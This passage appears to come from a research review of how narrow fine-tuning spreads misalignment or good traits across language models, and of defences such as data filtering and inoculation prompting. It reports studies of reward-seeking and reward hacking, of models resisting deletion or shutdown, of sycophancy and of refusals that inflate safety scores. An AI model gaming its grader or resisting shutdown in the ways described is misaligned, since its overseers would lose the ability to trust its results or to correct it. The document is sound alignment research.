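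| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the top five, so the effect does not depend on the layer alone. Swapping the three shared heads between models also preserved most of their effect on which answers the models preferred. But the test used only nine questions, and Haseeb and Tahir did not train a model on code, so their result does not contradict Li and colleagues' result.

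Li and colleagues also tested the persona explanation more directly by comparing four original models instructed to be evil with versions fine-tuned on insecure code. In the fine-tuned models, evilness fell with distance from the training data (average correlation −0.75), whereas in the instructed models it was not consistently related to distance (−0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

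That conclusion is too strong. The average for the instructed models combines very different results, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. The Olmo result is about the same as that of the fine-tuned Olmo model. Also, an instruction to be evil applies equally to every question, while a persona learned from examples could be more active on questions that resemble them. The comparison is therefore evidence against a uniform switch to an evil character, but not against the idea that fine-tuning recruits a persona.

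There is still evidence that persona directions can cause misalignment in an untouched chat model, and that removing a persona subspace during training on bad advice prevents it. But the claim that one direction explains emergent misalignment for every kind of training data does not hold, at least for Olmo and Qwen. GPT-4o may be different, because the activity of its toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones whether they had been trained on code or on advice.

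### Damage to the model's characters

Under persona recruitment, fine-tuning makes the Assistant darker but leaves the model able to play other characters as well as before. Costa and Vicente argue that fine-tuning damages this ability, and they call the damage persona-model collapse. Their main evidence is that fine-tuned models gave extreme and inconsistent answers to the moral questionnaire when answering as each of 100 characters.

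Consistency here is 1/σ, where σ is the average standard deviation of ten answers to the same question in the same role. It fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss would have occurred without any harmful examples. But when a model trained on secure code changed its answer, it usually moved by one point on the six-point scale, while a model trained on insecure code often moved by two or more. GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of role and question after training on insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

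A general loss of ability does not explain this. None of the four model families did detectably worse on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o also made no mistakes in 300 trials of a simple lookup task that used the same answer format as the questionnaire. The shift to extreme answers appeared again on a personality questionnaire, where GPT-4o chose the highest or lowest rating 60% of the time after training on insecure code, 27% after training on secure code and 30% before fine-tuning.

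The internal evidence is weaker. Costa and Vicente represented 1,000 characters as vectors in a large Qwen model and calculated

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the vectors along one direction. The formula is the one behind the effective number of neurons in the addition networks, and here it gives the effective number of directions along which characters differ. Moving every character equally far towards "evil" would leave it unchanged, so a fall means that the characters have become less distinct in some way. At the final layer it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than the change after secure code. But averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two kinds of training was only half a point.

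No experiment has shown that this loss causes misaligned answers, and it could be a side effect of the same training. Costa and Vicente suggest that the model's representations of "assistant", "helpful" and various harmful notions merge, which would explain why the answers become harmful as well as erratic. However, GPT-4o's answers to open-ended questions stayed almost fully coherent, with an average coherence score of 95.8 out of 100, even though they became much less aligned.

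Ordinary fine-tuning can also cause some broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted answers caused some too. The upvoted answers seem unlikely to suggest a malicious character to the model, so part of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning weakening what the model learned in earlier training.

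### Release of suppressed abilities

Pretraining teaches a model to write many kinds of harmful text, and safety training makes it refuse. Perhaps narrow fine-tuning only weakens the safety training, which lets the model use harmful abilities it already had. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how models store these abilities, and Zhang and colleagues cite their work as an example of this explanation of emergent misalignment.

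Orgad and colleagues looked for individual weights that help a model comply with harmful requests. If L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, setting a weight W to zero changes L by approximately

−W × ∂L/∂W

A large positive value means the model would become much less likely to write the answer. The researchers set the weights with the largest values to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Removing about one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000 made models much worse at answering harmful requests, even when an attack had disabled their refusals. Most other abilities survived, though the models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests.

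Weights that the researchers found using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions to injure people. Safety training seems to separate harmful abilities from ordinary ones. The separation was clearer in aligned models than in pretrained ones, and across saved versions of Olmo it grew once training began to reward preferred answers over worse ones. So the model contains a compact, shared mechanism for answering harmful requests, which fine-tuning could in principle release.

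Removing those weights before fine-tuning did not prevent emergent misalignment, though it should have if this release were the cause. Orgad and colleagues could reduce emergent misalignment only by removing a different set of weights, which they found using answers from models already fine-tuned on bad advice. When they removed this set from the original model, later fine-tuning caused much less broad misalignment. Removing weights found with one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind too.

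These models still learned to give the bad advice. Nadaf's removal of the persona subspace eliminated the advice as well as the spread, so the newer result is better evidence that the spread depends on something separable from the narrow behaviour. Orgad and colleagues did not test whether the weights they removed are related to personas.

Two of Betley and colleagues' controls also count against the explanation that narrow training simply releases behaviour that safety training had suppressed. A pretrained model with no safety training still became broadly misaligned, while models trained to comply with harmful requests did not.

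If fine-tuning mainly undoes the training that followed pretraining, fine-tuned models should behave like their pretrained versions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 320 questions about harmful subjects, and all seven fine-tuned models had significantly different scores from their pretrained versions. In six of the seven, the scores were correlated across questions, but the average correlation was only 0.30. Some of that correlation may arise because certain questions are more likely to get harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by comparing the fine-tuned models with an unrelated pretrained model.

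### Why the broad solution may be easier

Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model trained on bad medical advice rarely learns to give it without changing in other ways, because the narrow solution is more complicated than a general one. The narrow solution requires both a tendency to give bad advice and a restriction to medicine, but the training data contains no good advice on other subjects from which the model could learn the restriction.

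Soligo and colleagues compare the broad and narrow solutions on efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it fits the training data better for a given size of weight change, and more stable if small disturbances to the weights worsen that fit less. The broad solution is better on both measures. To get a narrowly misaligned model, they had to penalise changes to its answers on other subjects.

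A small example shows how efficiency can favour the broad solution. Suppose a model represents a medical question as (1, 0.5), where the first number means "someone wants advice" and the second means "this is medical". A financial question is (1, 0). The model's tendency to give bad advice is the dot product of the question with two weights, both initially zero. Training must raise this tendency to 1 for medical questions. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.89, but it also raises the tendency to 0.8 for financial questions. The only change that works without affecting financial questions is (0, 2), which is more than twice as long. Gradient training from zero finds the shorter one. The economy and similarity explanations are therefore compatible, since the tendency spreads because the two questions share their first number.

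Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. Misalignment mostly depended on how well the model had learned the training data. On 24 questions, some runs seemed up to 17 points better aligned than others that fit the data no better. With 320 questions, the largest difference was about two points, so the apparent successes were probably noise. This result agrees with the economy argument but supports it only weakly, because changing the learning rate schedule does not train the model to treat other subjects differently.

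### General strategies in reinforcement learning

A related argument applies to reinforcement learning. A model can get reward through habits that suit each training environment, or by working out what the grader rewards, which helps in every environment. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to examine when this general strategy, called reward-seeking, prevails. Reward-seeking becomes more common while it gets more reward than the local habits, but those habits improve with practice, so the outcome depends on which grows faster.

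A simplified case with invented numbers shows why the variety of training matters. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model thinks about the grader. Doing so earns g = 0.2 more reward per attempt than the local habits, until the habits catch up after 1,000 steps of training in that environment. There are N environments, and half of any change in p in one environment carries over to each of the others. The combined effect on each environment is m = 1 + 0.5(N − 1) times as large as it would be alone. Each step then changes the log-odds of p by

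Δ log(p / (1 − p)) = m g p(1 − p)

The factor p appears on the right-hand side because training can only reinforce reasoning that the model tries. While p is small, each step lowers 1/p by about m × g.

Suppose p starts at 1 in 1,000, so 1/p is 1,000. With one environment, m = 1, and 1,000 steps lower 1/p by 200, to 800. The model then thinks about the grader in 0.125% of its attempts, and growth stops because the advantage has gone. With ten environments, m = 5.5, and each step lowers 1/p by about 1.1. Reward-seeking passes half of all attempts after about 920 steps and reaches 99% by step 1,000. The ten environments use 10,000 steps in total, but 10,000 steps in a single environment would have had no more effect than the first 1,000.

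If p starts at 1 in 10,000 instead, reward-seeking needs 100 environments to take over. So a strategy that is ten times rarer at the start needs about ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relation in its fuller model, where the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A strategy that starts more common also grows faster, which Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer". The model's habits before reinforcement learning could therefore determine which strategy takes over.

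The result depends on reward-seeking having an initial advantage and transferring between environments at least as well as the local skills do. A commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well, though it isn't reward-seeking. Varied environments may favour general strategies, including harmless ones.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it against real reinforcement learning runs. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

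It is still unclear whether ordinary reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

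This theory would predict the behaviour of the model that Anthropic trained on 80 hackable environments, which seemed to misbehave only to get a high score. It applies much less to insecure code, where the model learns from example answers to one kind of task.

### Which results separate the explanations

Each explanation makes at least one prediction that the others do not clearly make:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
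|---|---|---|
| Persona recruitment | Adding an existing persona direction causes misalignment without fine-tuning | Confirmed in several models |
| Similarity | Misalignment is greater on questions closer to the training data | Confirmed for groups of questions, but not for small changes in wording |
| Persona-model collapse | The model becomes worse at playing characters other than the Assistant | Confirmed, but much of the loss also follows harmless training |
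| Release | Removing the mechanism for answering harmful requests prevents misalignment | Contradicted |
| Economy | Fitting the data without broad misalignment takes a larger and less stable change | Supported for bad advice |

Of these explanations, only the simple version of release has failed a direct test. The others mostly explain different things and could all be partly right. For example, training may change broad behaviour because that is the easiest way to fit the examples, the nearest available change may be a shift towards an existing persona, and the shift may be strongest on questions that resemble the training data.

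The persona explanation has the most trouble accounting for the difference between models trained on code and models trained on advice. Nadaf removed the persona subspace during training on financial and sports advice but did not repeat the experiment with insecure code. If removing the subspace also prevented misalignment from code, the two kinds of training would probably share a mechanism despite their different directions. If it did not, a developer would need a separate forecast for each kind of data.

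To test for collapse, Costa and Vicente propose training a model on harmful data while penalising changes in how it plays other characters. If the model became just as misaligned, the loss of distinct characters could not be the cause.

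## What training for good or harmless traits does to other traits

Developers try not to train models on insecure code or bad medical advice, but they routinely train them to be honest, cooperative or cautious. If bad advice in one field makes a model worse in many, good advice might improve it broadly too. Experiments from 2026 show that this can happen, but also that training for a harmless trait sometimes strengthens a harmful one.

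### Rewarding good behaviour

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether good behaviour spreads during the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses for its own models. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about what could go wrong. A language model then wrote conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. In a health conversation, for example, a truthful model would correct an unsupported medical claim. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer.

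The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computation. They trained one on a standard mix of reinforcement learning data and the other on the same mix with 5% replaced by the new conversations, in which they rewarded good behaviour. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from that 5%, not from reinforcement learning in general.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score was 0.607 for the model with the new data and 0.406 for the standard one. The comparison also included 53 independently built evaluations, which cover lying, cheating on programming tasks, harmful advice and other behaviour. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the gains were statistically significant. The model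 did significantly worse on three evaluations.

A narrower experiment is better evidence of spread. This time the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the standard one on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of these gains were significant, and it was significantly worse on one evaluation. Jagadeesh and colleagues highlight four of the results, on scales where higher is better:

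| Evaluation | Standard model | Model with health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The reward-hacking score nearly tripled to 0.400, which is still low. The difference in general misalignment could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Good behaviour also spread in the opposite direction. A model trained on conversations from every domain except health and science did better on health evaluations. On OpenAI's blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the transfer from health surprised them at first, and compare it with OpenAI's earlier finding that bad health data causes broad misalignment.

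The gains came from the reward, not the subject matter. Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved the model on seven of ten representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations did not significantly improve it on any of them.

Some of the improvement comes from the model refusing more often. The model trained on all the domains refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% in everyday conversations, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the standard model. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both models answered, and still found an average gain of 0.110 across 20 evaluations. But seven of these evaluations test traits that the training rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.061, and there was practically none for deception in written reasoning or for scheming, so refusals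 may explain the improvement on those two. The reward-hacking result also depends on the measure. By another measure of misbehaviour on impossible coding tasks, both models had rates just under 50%.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Recognising a test is harder in the 16 evaluations that use data from real users. The model trained on beneficial traits did better than the standard one on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points.

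The model trained on beneficial traits kept its good behaviour fairly well under harmful prompts and fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to give bad medical guidance, the standard model's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the beneficial-trait model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Scores on three broader tests of alignment then fell by an average of 0.36 in a model that had received no reinforcement learning, and by 0.10 in the model trained on beneficial traits. Because the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, ordinary reinforcement learning might give the same protection.

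It is unclear how far these evaluations measure a single disposition. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. One factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Good behaviour on different tests seems to have some common source, but most of the variation has other sources.

### Holding out whole kinds of harm

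*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues), also from June 2026, found that refusals spread from one kind of harm to another in a much smaller model. The team started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. It gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

A larger model then rewrote the original model's answers to follow one of four constitutions, which are short lists of principles. Three represent consequentialism (judging acts by their results), deontology (following duties and prohibitions) and virtue ethics (cultivating good character). The fourth requires the model to serve humans and let them choose its goals. When a user asked how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the original model listed more than 35 methods. The rewritten answers were all refusals, but the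 consequentialist one cited the harm to the team, and the deontological one cited the co-worker's dignity.

Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples for each constitution, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten safety answers. In one narrow version, all the safety examples concerned harassment, and the researchers removed any that touched on chemical or biological topics. In another, all the safety examples concerned illegal acts and none involved misinformation. They then tested each version on the subject they had left out. The ranges show the results for the four constitutions:

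| Subject left out of training | Harmful answers before | After narrow training | After training on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological topics | 97.6% | 32–44% | 8–14% |
| Misinformation | 90.7% | 13–29% | 3–24% |

The starting model had no safety training, so it may simply have learned to refuse anything that sounds harmful. HarmBench contains only harmful requests and does not penalise a model for refusing too much.

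More specific attitudes also spread. After training on harassment alone, the deontological model agreed with 96% of statements typical of duty-based ethics, up from 63% before training, while the consequentialist model agreed with only 32%. This is evidence that the models learned more than a general habit of refusing. But the training answers often state the ethical principles outright, so many of the ideas the models later endorsed were already in the training data.

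### Measuring spillover between traits

Both of these studies trained for several kinds of good behaviour at once. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, instead brought out one trait at a time and measured what happened to the others. Their 24 traits include good ones such as cooperation and honesty, bad ones such as spitefulness and power-seeking, and others such as a taste for risk. The October 2026 study used Qwen3.5-9B, the pretrained version of the same model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers used four methods to bring out a trait, though only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four:

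- a system prompt, which is an instruction at the start of the conversation
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge's score for the trait as the reward

Spillover is the change in trait B when the researchers bring out trait A. The judge scores each answer for trait B from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues convert these scores to log-odds, which stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts for somewhat more than a rise from 50 to 75. They average the results over the test questions, subtract the original model's average, and express the difference in standard deviations. A spillover of +0.84 means trait B rose by 0.84 standard deviations.

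The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trait the researchers had brought out. Supervised fine-tuning on some harmless traits had much larger effects on harmful ones:

| Trait trained | Harmful trait that rose | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
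| Taste for risk | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Deontological ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Compliance with harmful requests means giving practical help to someone who wants to hurt, sabotage or take revenge on others. Training for cooperation also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user (−0.52 each). A model that learns to cooperate might go along with any request, but that would not explain why it also becomes more punitive.

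These are the largest effects among hundreds of pairs of traits, and the researchers ran each condition only once, so some of the figures are probably too high. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the effects, because every one in the table was positive in all three models. The spillover may come partly from the training answers, as well as from how the model represents the traits, because an answer written to show one trait usually hints at others.

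Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite two studies that found similar side effects. In one, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less accurate. In the other, training on a variety of good values also increased sycophancy.

### Models that claim to be sentient

Training a model to claim sentience had the largest effect in the spillover study, although the claim is harmless in itself. Part of the effect may have little to do with sentience, because training for harmless traits raised self-preservation more often than any other harmful trait.

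Other experiments show that a model's description of itself can affect what it tries to preserve. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that "I" means its weights, and others learned that it means the running process, the whole family of related models, the model's goal or its preferences. The training examples contained no claims about consciousness and no wishes.

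Even so, the models became more protective of whatever they identified with. The versions that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a plan to delete those weights. The corresponding increase was 52 points for versions that identified with the running process, but only 8 points for those that identified with the goal.

Hao and Ho also measured how strongly each version resisted losing things it did not identify with. Resistance fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the models did not become more protective in general. The versions that identified with their weights agreed to a shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model. The same self-description can therefore make a model accept one kind of shutdown and resist another, which a single self-preservation score would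 not show.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. These models were less easily swayed by questions that invite sycophancy than models trained in the opposite direction, but they did worse on a test of truthfulness. The researchers compared the two kinds of training with each other because any extra training tends to make a model somewhat worse. The results therefore don't show how either kind changed the original models. The experiment also cannot show that claims of feeling spread to self-preservation, because the training questions included "Do you want to continue existing?"

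### Drift that does not depend on the trained trait

Some changes occur whatever trait a developer trains. Hunter and colleagues call this drift and measure it as a trait's average change across all the runs that trained a different trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits lowered care for the user by an average of 0.99, raised claims of sentience by 0.72 and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Training for cooperation raised compliance by an average of 0.84 across the three models, but much of that increase might have occurred after training for almost any trait.

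Qwen3.5-9B drifted towards its pretrained version. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning undoes some of the character the model acquired when its developer turned it into an assistant. Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker resemblance in misaligned models, but they compared answers to individual questions rather than trait averages.

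Fine-tuning on neutral data, meaning answers not meant to bring out any trait, caused smaller changes. In Qwen3.5-9B, compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.15 and care for the user fell by 0.34. So the effect of fine-tuning on any text does not explain all of the drift.

A model can also pick up traits from the model that wrote its training answers. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on neutral answers written by three other models. Its traits clearly moved towards those of two of these models, but its resemblance to the third was no greater than chance.

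### Forecasting spillover

Hunter and colleagues tested many ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They ranked pairs of traits by predicted and by measured spillover and calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the trait | 0.58 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
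| Reinforcement learning for the trait | 0.42 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.24 |
| Spillover in the reverse direction | 0.18 |

The best forecast requires a developer to run the same fine-tuning on another model first. Using a system prompt takes much less work, but drift did equally well, and the drift forecast for a trait is nearly the same whichever other trait the developer trains. Much of the predictable spillover therefore doesn't depend on which trait is trained. Drift shared by several models could also account for some of the 0.71.

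Claude Opus 5.5 made its predictions from a description of the experiment and the definitions of the traits. The researchers asked it to reason from various theories, including the theory that fine-tuning shifts the Assistant's persona. None of the theories clearly improved its predictions compared with letting it use its intuition.

Correlations between traits in humans predicted spillover onto some traits well and others poorly. Predicted and observed spillover had correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, but −0.14 for self-preservation. The human correlations also predicted the wrong direction for all four main side effects of training for cooperation.

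The equation for small training steps predicts that, for equal rewards, training for trait A changes trait B as much as training for B changes A. After supervised fine-tuning, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training a model to seek power and seeing what else changes is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to find the harmless traits whose training increases power-seeking.

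After reinforcement learning, the correlation for reversed pairs was 0.56. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards the same score that the researchers later measure, as the equation assumes, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of 50 particular answers.

Liu and colleagues found more symmetry in a study of values from the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They trained four pretrained models on each of 49 values and measured the effects on 66. When they compared each table of effects with a symmetrical version of itself, the average correlation was 0.89. This figure should be about √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between pairs and their reverses, so r is roughly 0.6. They used thousands of examples for each value and a different measure of spillover, so it is unclear which difference between the studies explains the greater symmetry.

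Written descriptions of traits are almost useless for predicting how changing one trait will affect others. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 between spillover and the similarity of two values' written descriptions, compared with 0.45 for the best methods based on the model's activations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similarly low figure, 0.07 to 0.10, for predicting the side effects of steering from descriptions.

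People are not much better at foreseeing side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to create 6,575 small datasets that each cause at least one of eight behaviours. Many look like ordinary training data. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

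The study tested 21 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets. Each researcher read samples from several datasets and chose the behaviour each dataset would cause. They were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, but it chose the behaviour the search had aimed for in only 57%. Most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Predicting a common side effect every time can therefore look like insight into a particular dataset, just as drift can.

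Ye and colleagues also found that 72% of the datasets caused the intended behaviour in all five other models they tried, which supports using one model to forecast side effects in another. But the figure was only 53% for datasets whose effect none of three AI models had predicted, so such forecasts may be least reliable for the most surprising side effects.

### Why the studies reach different results

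In both OpenAI's study and the spillover study, training for one trait changed others. These changes were mostly good in OpenAI's study, but several were harmful in the spillover study. OpenAI's model refused more requests, while the models trained for cooperation refused fewer harmful ones.

The studies' results may differ partly because they used different comparisons. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared their model with one that had received equally long standard training, so any drift common to both cancels out. Hunter and colleagues compared each model with its original version, so drift counts as spillover. Developers need the first comparison to see what a dataset adds to training, and the second to see how a newly trained model will differ from the one people already use.

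OpenAI also rewarded many traits together, in conversations designed so that simply helping or refusing would be a poor answer. A model that learns cooperation alongside caution and concern for others should be less likely to help with revenge than one that learns cooperation alone. The training methods also differ, and even for the same trait, the spillover from reinforcement learning and from supervised fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.42. Training on OpenAI's traits one at a time, with the same standard model for comparison, would show whether combining them matters.

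The persona explanation fits some of these results. Rewarding careful answers about health could make the Assistant a more careful character on every subject. Hunter and colleagues also found three groups of traits that tend to change together in all three models, one of which includes narcissism, power-seeking and a taste for risk. But the persona explanation does not explain why the side effects depend so much on the training method. Neither study tested it by adding or removing a persona direction, so the evidence that training uses an existing mechanism is weaker for good behaviour than for bad advice.

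The studies also differed in the kinds of harm they tested for. OpenAI's average gain of 9.1 percentage points includes the three evaluations on which the model did significantly worse. HarmBench measures only whether a model helps with harmful requests. In the spillover study, models trained for virtue ethics and deontology became more spiteful or more intent on self-preservation. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models for the same ethical outlooks, but HarmBench could not have shown whether those models changed in the same way.

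## Interventions against spread and their side effects

Developers cannot always avoid training on flawed data, because large datasets contain unnoticed bad examples and some companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data. Rewarding beneficial traits gives some protection. Developers can also change the data, the prompts or the model's activations during training. Waiting until after training is risky, since Nadaf's three attempts to edit misalignment out of a model's weights failed.

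An intervention has to reduce the spread and still let the model learn the intended task. Most of these experiments use a bad task, such as writing insecure code, because training on such tasks is known to cause misalignment. Researchers still consider it a drawback if the model fails to learn the task, since the same intervention might also block a useful skill.

### Filtering the data

The obvious method is to remove the harmful examples. Vetter and colleagues point to a filter by Minegishi and colleagues (2026), which removes the fine-tuning examples closest to toxic features in a sparse autoencoder. The filter reduced misalignment by 34.5%, so most of the misalignment remained. The model also loses anything useful in the removed examples.

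How harmful a dataset looks is a poor predictor of how much misalignment it will cause. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) had four datasets rated for explicit harm and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on each. Advice on extreme sports had the highest rating (66.1) but led to misaligned answers only 6.4% of the time, compared with 21.7% for bad medical advice, which was rated 48.0.

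It may be better to test whether a harmful persona makes the examples easier to predict. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o and measured the model's loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. A developer could run this test before training. Drake and Eberstadt used a version of this test that measures how steeply the loss changes along a persona direction, and it ranked their four datasets in the right order. But they ran it on models they had already fine-tuned, so they did not predict the order before training.

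### Mixing in good examples

Adding good examples to the training data avoids having to find the bad ones. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, and mixed in ordinary questions with helpful answers equal to 5% of the original data.

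In one version they chose the good examples at random. In another they chose examples that a misaligned model would find much harder to predict than an aligned one. The score for each example was

s = (L₁ − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

where L₀ is the original model's loss on the answer, L₁ is the average loss of several misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low values of L₀ from dominating the ranking. If L₀ is 1.0 and L₁ is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. The misaligned models came from other bad datasets, so the method did not depend on having seen the data it was defending against. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them.

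They also tested a penalty on any change in the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, compared with the original model. These are the averages over the four datasets, with one training run for each:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
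| Random good examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |
| Penalty on changes | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |

The selected examples nearly eliminated the spread, and the model still learned the trained behaviour in full. The penalty roughly halved the trained behaviour. It also stopped the model from learning to solve algebra problems in which the usual symbols swapped meanings. The model solved 30% to 38% of these problems after ordinary fine-tuning, and at most 1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. But the penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, so it may do harm only when a task requires answers to which the original model assigns very low probability.

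### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the bad answers but changes the prompts so that the user or developer appears to have asked for the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in October 2025, in two papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Suppose a training prompt asks for a function that adds two numbers and includes one test, in which 2 and 3 should give 5. The example answer cheats by returning 5 whatever the input. Inoculation then takes three steps:

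1. Add an instruction to the prompt that asks for code which passes the given test and fails on everything else.
2. Fine-tune the model on the new prompt and the old answer.
3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

The answer alone suggests a programmer who cheats. An honest programmer might write the same answer when given the instruction, so including the instruction makes the example weaker evidence about the model's character.

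The effect also follows from how training works. If the model chooses between a cheating answer and an honest one, and gives the cheating answer probability p, the training signal that favours cheating is proportional to 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.01 to 0.9 therefore reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1, and the signal shrinks in proportion. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

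Several results support this. Instructions that didn't describe the bad behaviour had little effect. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training also prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish with "You are Bob" in the prompt. The model learned to use capitals but was much less likely to use Spanish elsewhere. A similar attempt with a character who writes in capitals worked less well.

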